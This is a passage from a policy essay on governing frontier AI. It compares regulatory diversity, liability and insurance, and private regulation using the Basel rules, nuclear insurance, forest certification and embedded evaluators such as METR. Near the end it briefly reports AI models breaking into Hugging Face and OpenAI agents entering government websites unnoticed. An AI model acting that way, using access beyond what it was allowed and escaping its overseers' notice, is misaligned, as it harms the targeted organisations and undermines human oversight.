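Bunn thought mock attacks on nuclear plants could supply the missing data. Governments could run a similar test for AI by giving several evaluation institutes models with hidden flaws and recording which institutes missed each flaw. If every institute missed the same flaws, governments would know that the institutes were too much alike.

### The Basel banking rules

The main historical example of many regulators sharing a mistake comes from banking. The Basel Accords are international agreements on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Under the first accord, from 1988, a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to an ordinary company, but only $4 for every $100 of home mortgages. This gave banks in dozens of countries the same reason to favor mortgages. If the rule required too little capital for the risk of mortgages, all of those countries were exposed to the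 same error.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, blames this kind of uniformity for spreading the financial crisis that began in 2007. She argues in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* that harmonized rules led banks worldwide to adopt broadly similar strategies, so an error by regulators contributed to a global crisis. *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (Romano 2019) makes the general argument that when harmonized rules steer banks into a bad strategy, the damage will spread beyond one country. As a remedy, she would keep the Basel framework but create a way for countries to experiment within it.

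One objection is that banks tend to become alike even without the Basel rules. *Appreciating diversity* summarizes several reasons given by the economists Charles Goodhart and Wolf Wagner. Banks that fail together are more likely to get a bailout, and no single bank takes account of the extra danger it creates by copying the others. If this is correct, abolishing the common rules would not restore diversity. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) criticize the third Basel accord for ignoring the problem and want regulators to encourage diversity.

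Not everyone thinks the agreements were strong enough to do so much harm. Levinson (2010), in *Faulty Basel*, is as critical of financial diplomacy as Romano, but he argues that international agreements did little to prevent the meltdown, which is different from saying they caused it.

The United States also had several banking regulators, but they provided little protection. In 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, changed its legal status so that the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, would oversee it. Congress later abolished that office. Canada applied the Basel rules but demanded more capital than they required and also capped banks' total borrowing. None of Canada's major banks failed.

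Romano's mechanism is plausible, but it is hard to say how much of the crisis it explains. The Canadian example suggests that the main danger is treating a common rule as sufficient. A shared minimum that countries can exceed keeps some of the diversity she wants while making it harder for banks to shop for a regulator like Countrywide's.

### American states and federal preemption

The United States is having this argument about AI. Congress has not passed a general AI law, so the states have written their own. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group whose count is reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many of these laws concern everyday harms. A few deal with catastrophic risk, including California's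 2025 law, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, after legislators agreed to bring their stricter bill closer to California's. The similarity makes compliance easier, but if California's legislators overlooked something, New York's probably did too.

Industry groups want federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law. CCIA estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, nearly all from extra tax revenue as companies adopt AI faster. That figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is easier to believe the simpler complaint that complying with many different laws is expensive.

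Attempts to preempt state AI laws have mostly failed so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, disputes that either the president or the commission has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

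Federal pressure may have had some effect on state AI laws. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mostly requires companies to give notice. EPIC says the new law drops many of the old one's safety and testing requirements. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto.

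The main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption. The version they introduced in July had no time limit on preemption. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, objected that the preemption would take effect at once, while the private market for safety assurance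 that the bill relies on would take years to set up.

Trahan's side also makes a redundancy argument. Under the June draft, state attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal government so that Washington "isn't a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). This would help if federal officials were lazy, understaffed or captured, but it wouldn't fix a flaw in the standard itself, because every enforcer would apply the same standard.

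On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changes the clause to "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This is close to the Canadian approach to Basel and answers much of the objection to a single standard, though someone would have to decide which laws count as more protective. By the end of November she had not released the full text. State AI laws remain in force because no federal statute overrides them. Democrats will control both houses of Congress in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, although they think a federal standard is now possible.

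### The strictest rule or the laxest?

If companies could escape strict states by moving to lenient ones, having many regulators would offer little protection. Whether they can depends largely on whether a rule applies where a company sells or where it is based. California's limits on car exhaust apply to cars sold there, so a carmaker gains nothing by moving its factory to Ohio. California is a large market, and carmakers have often found it cheaper to build one cleaner model for the whole country than to build two. By contrast, after the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that a national bank could charge customers anywhere the interest rate its home state allowed, Citibank moved its credit card business to South Dakota, which had lifted its cap on rates.

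Most AI rules, including the EU's AI Act, resemble the car rules. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Texas would probably still have to obey California's law if it kept its customers in California. A company can test a model and write a safety plan once for every market, so it makes sense to do both to the strictest standard. There is little direct evidence about AI companies, but for these duties the strictest rule in a large market is more likely to spread than the laxest.

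There are two important exceptions. First, a company can change a product by location or withhold it, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its models that handle images out of the EU. Europeans avoid the everyday harms of using the product, but they are no safer from a pathogen that someone elsewhere uses it to make. Second, a rule that depends on sales may not cover a model used only inside the company that developed it, so a developer could still gain by doing its riskiest work in a lenient country.

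When the strictest rule spreads, it removes much of the diversity that was supposed to catch mistakes. If every large developer follows California's rule in all 50 states, nobody can compare the results with those of a different rule in Texas, and a mistake in California's rule affects the whole country.

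## Can liability and insurance restrain AI developers?

Liability law lets lawmakers leave much of the decision about what precautions to take to developers, whereas a safety rule requires lawmakers to decide in advance what developers should do. People can sue a company that has harmed them, so a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for precautions that no legislator thought of. Liability is also decentralized, since any victim or state can bring a case and many courts hear such cases.

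Suppose a developer believes that a flaw in its model has a 10% chance each year of causing $500 million in harm. If a court would make it pay, the flaw costs it an average of $50 million a year. A fix that halved the chance would be worth up to $25 million a year to the developer. A developer that prefers a steady cost to an occasional huge one buys insurance. The insurer then bears the loss, so it has reason to estimate the risk, charge careless developers more, require precautions and turn away the worst applicants.

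Insurance can restrain AI developers only if they are liable for the harm they cause, because a company that no court would order to pay has no liability to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group whose draft report suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose.

### When a developer has to pay

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Product liability, which covers injuries from defective products, is strict in name. But in cases about a product's design, most American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which brings it close to negligence.

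Courts often judge reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does. If every developer skips a safety test, a court may well excuse the one whose model causes a disaster. Strict liability avoids this problem. It already applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes extending it to frontier AI. The main objection is that developers receive only part of the benefit of a useful model, so if they must pay for all of the harm, they may withhold models that would do more good than harm.

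Product liability also has a gap. It developed for things that companies sell, so it may not apply to a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has bought it.

### Harm larger than the company

Liability is a weak deterrent when the potential harm is greater than everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer cannot pay more than $100 billion, so its expected payment is only $100 million, or 1% of the expected harm. A precaution that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would spare other people about $5 billion in expected harm but save the developer only $50 million, so the developer would have no financial reason to take it.

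Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, compared the cost that society would want to minimize with the cost the company faces:

society's cost = *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

company's cost = *x* + *p*(*x*) × *A*

Here *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *L* the harm and *A* the company's assets. When *A* is far below *L*, the company takes too little care. It may also start an activity it should have avoided. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

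Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. If the developer could halve its risk for $80 million, it would refuse under strict liability, because doing so would save it only $50 million. Under negligence, if courts treated the precaution as reasonable care, the developer would escape liability by taking it and save $100 million. Strict liability is therefore less attractive for the largest disasters than it first appears, provided courts know which precautions to require. The developer would not spend $1 billion on precautions under either rule.

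Judgment-proof companies also have little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium for full cover on losses he could never have paid himself. Governments could make insurance compulsory, but this can make companies less careful. If a utility with $200 million must carry a $1 billion policy, and the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them less than it would with its own money at stake. Governments could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. That would keep the companies' own money at risk, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that it could also keep out some companies that should be allowed to operate.

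### Damages for a disaster that has not happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters after which nobody could compensate the victims. Weil therefore wants courts to act in smaller cases, where a system causes harm that its developer can pay for. If the same conduct risked a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk. In a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil combined this with strict liability and compulsory insurance that scales with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

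In the example above, $9.9 billion of the expected harm would go unpaid. If the same carelessness had a 10% chance of causing one smaller accident that reached court, the punitive damages would have to be $99 billion, nearly everything the developer owns. If the chance were 1%, they would have to be $990 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. But if the developer could expect 20 such accidents, $495 million for each would be enough. The method therefore works best when many smaller accidents with the same cause would come before a catastrophe, which might not happen with an engineered pathogen.

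A jury would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was. Experts disagree enormously about this, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too high. American law also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and courts usually reserve such awards for malicious or reckless conduct. Some states, including California and New York, forbid insurers to cover punitive damages, so insurers there would not pay the part of the award meant to account for the catastrophe.

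Developers might also concentrate on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and neglect catastrophic risks. Weil accepts this, and in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* he proposes setting high damages only where reducing the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger risk. The principle is right, but applying it requires courts to understand the causes of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

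Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be central because it addresses what he considers the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. He concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability does little to fund safety research that benefits every developer. Three critics of Weil think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI directly. Weil has a strong case for harms that a developer can pay for, but the critics seem closer to the truth about the largest harms.

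### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance gives companies a reason to be less careful, since somebody else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers reduce harm overall only if their inspections and conditions more than make up for it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the evidence on when they do. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but says it did not fund the research.) He is most optimistic when:

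- The victims are strangers. Customers who fear a product can stop buying it, so companies already have a reason to protect them.
- A few large policies carry most of the risk, which makes it worth the insurer's while to inspect each company closely.
- The harm is accidental. Insurers find crime and deliberate misuse much harder to reduce.
- Claims arrive soon after the mistake. Asbestos lawsuits came decades later, when higher premiums could no longer change anyone's behavior.
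- The insurer specializes in one industry or, better still, belongs to its policyholders.
- The insurer has few competitors, so rivals cannot use its safety research to undercut it.
- Liability is strict and clear, so that preventing harm is cheaper than arguing about fault.

Pollution insurance fits this pattern. The studies Trout cites suggest that cover for rare, severe accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, made companies safer, while cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made them more careless.

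Trout thinks insurers could do a great deal about catastrophic AI accidents, but only with government help. He would require the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and forbid insurers to exclude biological harm or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only the firm that owns it, because paying a captive mostly moves money within the same business and its managers have little independence to demand precautions. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse to provide cover above about $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a jointly owned insurer, and to threaten to make the insurance industry create a pool if the developers don't.

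He concludes, to his surprise, that judgment-proofness is not the main problem. Companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could easily pay $20 billion, and he worries more about overconfident founders and the race for market share. But he picked $20 billion because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Every developer is judgment-proof against $10 trillion in harm, and a $2 billion policy would pay only 0.02% of it. If such a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening, the insurer's expected loss from it is only $2 million. The insurer has much more reason to prevent $2 billion accidents, which are presumably more common. The policy would protect the public from the larger disaster only to the extent that precautions against the smaller accidents also prevent it.

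### Nuclear and cyber insurance

Nuclear power is one of Trout's best examples. American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers did not offer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 ended the deadlock by requiring operators to carry insurance, directing claims to that insurance, and committing the government to pay for losses above the insured amount, up to a limit on total liability. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums for those that do badly.

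The insurers also seem to have judged the risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in every 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

The insurers' effect on plant safety is harder to judge, because a federal agency also licenses and inspects every reactor. The insurers also put up little money, and the pool's maximum cover has barely grown since 1957 after inflation. Even with the contributions that all reactor owners must make after an accident, about $16 billion is available, roughly a tenth of the Japanese government's estimate of the cost of Fukushima.

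The history also casts doubt on whether insurers could stop a dangerous technology by refusing to cover it. Insurers refused to cover nuclear plants, and Congress changed the law so that utilities could build them anyway. A government that considers AI vital to its economy or army could do the same. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, already calls on Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, partly so that businesses will adopt AI faster. CSIS concedes that the nuclear comparison is imperfect. The United States has about a hundred reactors at known sites, and an accident happens at one of them, whereas a defect in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once.

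Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied its record for lessons about AI. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers may also have helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms. Trout answers that insurers priced the total risk fairly well. In 2017, the year of the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, claims cost them only about 32 cents for every dollar of premiums. But an insurer can make money from careless customers if it charges them enough, so profits are weak evidence of better security.

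Insurers helped make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, a standard precaution, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. An outsider can check for it fairly easily, but checking whether a model could help someone design a pathogen is much harder. An insurer that cannot do so is in the same position as the one that could not judge the utility's training.

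### AI cover in 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because nobody had excluded them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers have begun to exclude them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. By late April state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to a report that CSIS cites. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover merely because a plaintiff claimed that AI was involved.

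Not all insurers have used the exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

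A few specialist insurers are moving the other way. Munich Re pays if a model's performance falls below an agreed level, Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover, and Trout's employer offers up to $50 million. Frontier developers need far more cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle one copyright case. Both have reportedly looked into captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, but Trout would not let them use captives to meet his requirement. He also thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

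CSIS calls insurers' refusal to cover AI regulation "by withdrawal". It mostly restrains companies that use AI, rather than the developers it should restrain. A hospital or law firm may decide not to use AI that it cannot insure, but a frontier developer can raise billions from investors and continue without insurance.

Legislators have done little to change this. No American law requires frontier developers to insure against catastrophe, although the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance like that for nuclear power plants. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that dealt with developers' liability for harm. The state's 2025 law leaves liability out and limits penalties to $1 million per violation, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. That limit is 0.001% of the value of a $100 billion company.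 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed letting people sue over AI systems under federal product liability rules, and Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed shielding developers from some suits if they publish information about their models. Congress has passed neither bill.

### Proof, borders and open models

For now, the main tests of liability involve everyday harms. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with states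 on policy. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

These suits give OpenAI a reason to make ChatGPT safer for its users, and plaintiffs could bring them without waiting for Congress or a world body to act. Conversation records give plaintiffs good evidence, but they may still struggle to prove that a chatbot caused a death. States often have an easier task, because consumer protection laws generally let them seek penalties for misleading claims without proving that the product injured a particular person.

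Proof would be much harder after a catastrophe. Investigators might never learn that the makers of a pathogen had used a model, or which one. The developer could argue that the makers would have found the same information elsewhere, and that their crime was the real cause of the deaths. Cases of lost control might be simpler, but only if someone could identify the system. When AI models broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that they were its own, but another developer might have kept quiet. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

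The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such cases easier to win. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive, which will cover software and AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The revised directive lets courts presume causation in some technically complex cases, but Andrea Bertolini, a law professor whom CSIS quotes, believes that it keeps the limitations that made the original largely ineffective.

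For liability to restrain a developer, courts must also be able to collect what it owes. In 2025 Missouri won a judgment of about $24 billion against China in an American court over China's conduct early in the COVID-19 pandemic. China had not taken part in the case and rejected the judgment. A Chinese AI company with customers and property in the United States would have more to lose by ignoring an American court, but one without them could probably do so safely.

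Developers of open-weight models are the hardest to restrain this way. They cannot control copies of a model once it is released, so an insurer can demand little of them after that. Those who remove a model's safeguards may be anonymous and own almost nothing. A strict enough rule might persuade American and European companies to stop publishing their most capable models, but people could still download models from developers in countries where the rule did not apply.

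## Can companies, standards bodies and auditors regulate AI across borders?

A court can seldom collect damages from a company that has no customers or property in its country, but private rules can cross borders without a treaty. If a furniture chain refuses wood from uncertified forests, loggers on every continent have a reason to get certified. Scholars use the term transnational private regulation for cross-border rules of conduct that companies, associations or civil-society groups write and enforce. Private bodies such as ICANN and the IETF (which writes technical standards) already run important parts of the internet. The obvious candidates to regulate AI this way are the developers, the organizations that write industrial standards, and the auditors and evaluators who check other people's claims.

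### Sharing the work of regulation

*The Governance Triangle* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) sorts regulatory schemes by who runs them. The triangle's corners are states, firms and civil-society groups, and a scheme lies closest to whichever has the most say. An industry's own code of conduct belongs in the firms' corner. The Kimberley Process, which tries to stop diamond sales from funding wars, lies nearer the middle because all three take part.

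They think an effective scheme needs independence from the companies it regulates, representation of the people it affects, expertise, and the capacity to carry out inspections and act on the findings. Companies, campaign groups and governments each lack at least one of these. Companies know their own technology but are not independent. Campaign groups are independent but usually can't get into a factory. Governments can punish people, but they often lack expertise and their authority mostly ends at the border. This describes AI well, since developers have much of the expertise and nearly all of the evidence.

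A government can combine these strengths without taking over. In *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015), Abbott, Snidal, Philipp Genschel and Bernhard Zangl describe orchestration, in which a public body governs indirectly by enlisting intermediaries and supporting them with money, expertise, publicity or an endorsement. For example, the UN Environment Programme wanted large companies to report their environmental effects but could not make them, so it backed the Global Reporting Initiative, which American nonprofits had started. Companies in many countries adopted the initiative's guidelines. The public body cannot give an intermediary orders, so orchestration works only if the intermediary already wants roughly the same result and has some influence over the companies.

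### Forests, chemicals and nuclear plants

Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. The next year environmental groups, timber companies and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Independent certifiers inspect forests against its rules, and shops sell the wood under its label. A certifier can withdraw a certificate, and the owner may then lose customers. Demand grew after activists campaigned against Home Depot, which promised in 1999 to prefer certified wood.

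Certification has had mixed effects on forests. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) compared villages in certified logging concessions in Indonesian Borneo with similar villages in uncertified ones. They estimated that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) made a similar comparison in Mexico and found no detectable effect. The FSC covers only about 4% of the world's forest, mostly outside the tropics. Landowners who disliked its rules could choose a rival label, now called PEFC, which covers a larger area.

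The chemical industry's program did worse. American companies launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required members to adopt the program's codes of practice, but at first it required no outside inspection and expelled nobody. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tracked 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that plants must report under federal law. Members improved no faster than other companies, and by some estimates more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that a program without sanctions attracts companies that want a better reputation without making the effort to improve.

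In later work, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners did not. But they also estimated that membership made accidents about 69% less likely. One explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and gets into the newspapers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people, who may never notice. If so, a voluntary AI program would probably do more to prevent embarrassing incidents than to reduce the less visible risks that developers impose on other people.

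Nuclear operators have the best record of the three. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every utility with a reactor joined. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, spend about two weeks at a plant and grade it. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how chief executives learned their grades at an annual meeting in front of their peers. The executives cared about the grades because they expected another serious accident anywhere to ruin them all. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. But Rees had no comparison group, and the federal regulator tightened its own rules over the same period.

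His account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. The institute criticized the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. The institute then sent a scathing letter to the company, whose top executives soon left.

The international version is weaker. Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, after Chernobyl, to carry out similar reviews worldwide. Tokyo Electric Power, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, was a member at the time of the 2011 disaster, and Japan's nuclear safety regulator then belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The association has since made its reviews more frequent, but it still cannot close a plant and depends on each country's regulator to do so.

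These cases suggest that a shared reputation is not enough, because chemical companies also had one after Bhopal. Pressure from customers can help, as it did for timber, but it is not essential, since few American households could choose who generated their electricity. Sanctions matter most. They can be commercial, as when a landowner loses a certificate, or come from a regulator willing to act when peers fail. Chemical companies also had a federal regulator, but Responsible Care gave it no inspectors' reports to act on.

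### Developers' own rules

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework. It names dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company will apply once its tests show that a model has such a capability. The company sets the thresholds for these safeguards, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

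Under a company framework, the developer also decides when a model has reached a threshold, and outside experts can disagree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's assessment of the risk that AI could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

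International standards are harder for one company to rewrite. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by two Geneva standards organizations, covers how an organization manages AI. To meet it, a company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct problems, and an accredited certifier can then confirm that it does. Because the same certificate is recognizable everywhere, a customer in Brazil can demand it from a supplier in Canada. But the standard applies to the company's management system and doesn't limit what a model may do.

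A company with a good management system can still make an unsafe product. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company PIP had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system after visits announced in advance. Hundreds of thousands of women in about 65 countries had received the implants. An AI developer could likewise keep excellent records of its assessment of a model and still get the assessment wrong.

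The industry's main trade group is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members share safety research and some information about threats, but the forum cannot punish them.

The best evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from companies in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

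The scores measure what companies disclosed by the end of 2024, so a company that had good security but didn't disclose it would score badly. That companies could leave this out is still a serious weakness of the commitments, because nobody had set up a way to check them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Membership may help, but the members are also among the largest companies, with the most staff to write reports and the most reason to expect scrutiny.

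### A market for regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes combining private expertise with government enforcement. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which would write detailed rules, test models and inspect the company. The regulators would compete for customers by finding cheaper and better methods. The government would check their results and revoke the license of any regulator that let developers miss the targets. Several governments could license the same regulator, so a developer might deal with one organization in many countries.

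Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this, but it can do so only if it can measure the outcomes under each regulator. That is feasible for common harms, such as how often a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, but harder for rare catastrophes. A regulator could tolerate a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of catastrophe for decades without one happening, and its record would look the same as a much stricter competitor's.

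Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a game-theory model in *Both Eyes Open* to study how governments should pay regulators under the proposal. They found that regulators rewarded only for catching unsafe developers have little reason to improve their tests once developers behave just well enough to avoid being caught. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the payment when the government finds they missed something they should have caught.

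There is also good experimental evidence that auditors are more honest when the companies they audit do not choose or pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and their plants went on to pollute less.

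Some AI companies have proposed parts of such a system. Anthropic has suggested assigning assessors to developers at random (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*). Google wants a body that the industry funds and the government supervises, according to the same paper. Developers would submit self-certifications to this body before releasing a much more capable model, and established audit firms would initially focus on whether a company had followed its own process. The Gujarat results support Anthropic's idea. Google's version would do little about a developer that followed an inadequate process.

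The Legal Services Act 2007, which governs lawyers in England and Wales, is probably the closest existing law to a regulatory market. Under it, a public board oversees several approved regulators, and some firms can choose among them. The system has not prevented serious failures. In 2023 the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed with more than £60 million of its clients' money missing, and a review for the board found that the firm's regulator had not acted adequately.

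The idea has influenced AI bills. California's Senate Bill 813, which stalled in 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act, now before the House, also relies on a private market for safety assurance.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies put some of these ideas into practice in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information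 and ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report from inside the company, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still cannot check much of its reasoning.

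Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, and it reflects an important difference between AI and nuclear power. American utilities in the 1980s mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by letting each other's engineers inspect their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a detail that would help outsiders judge a risk may also help a rival build a stronger model.

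Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but that doesn't make the evaluators useless. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, researchers at Transluce found that OpenAI's agents had entered websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which OpenAI had not noticed.

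### The White House accord

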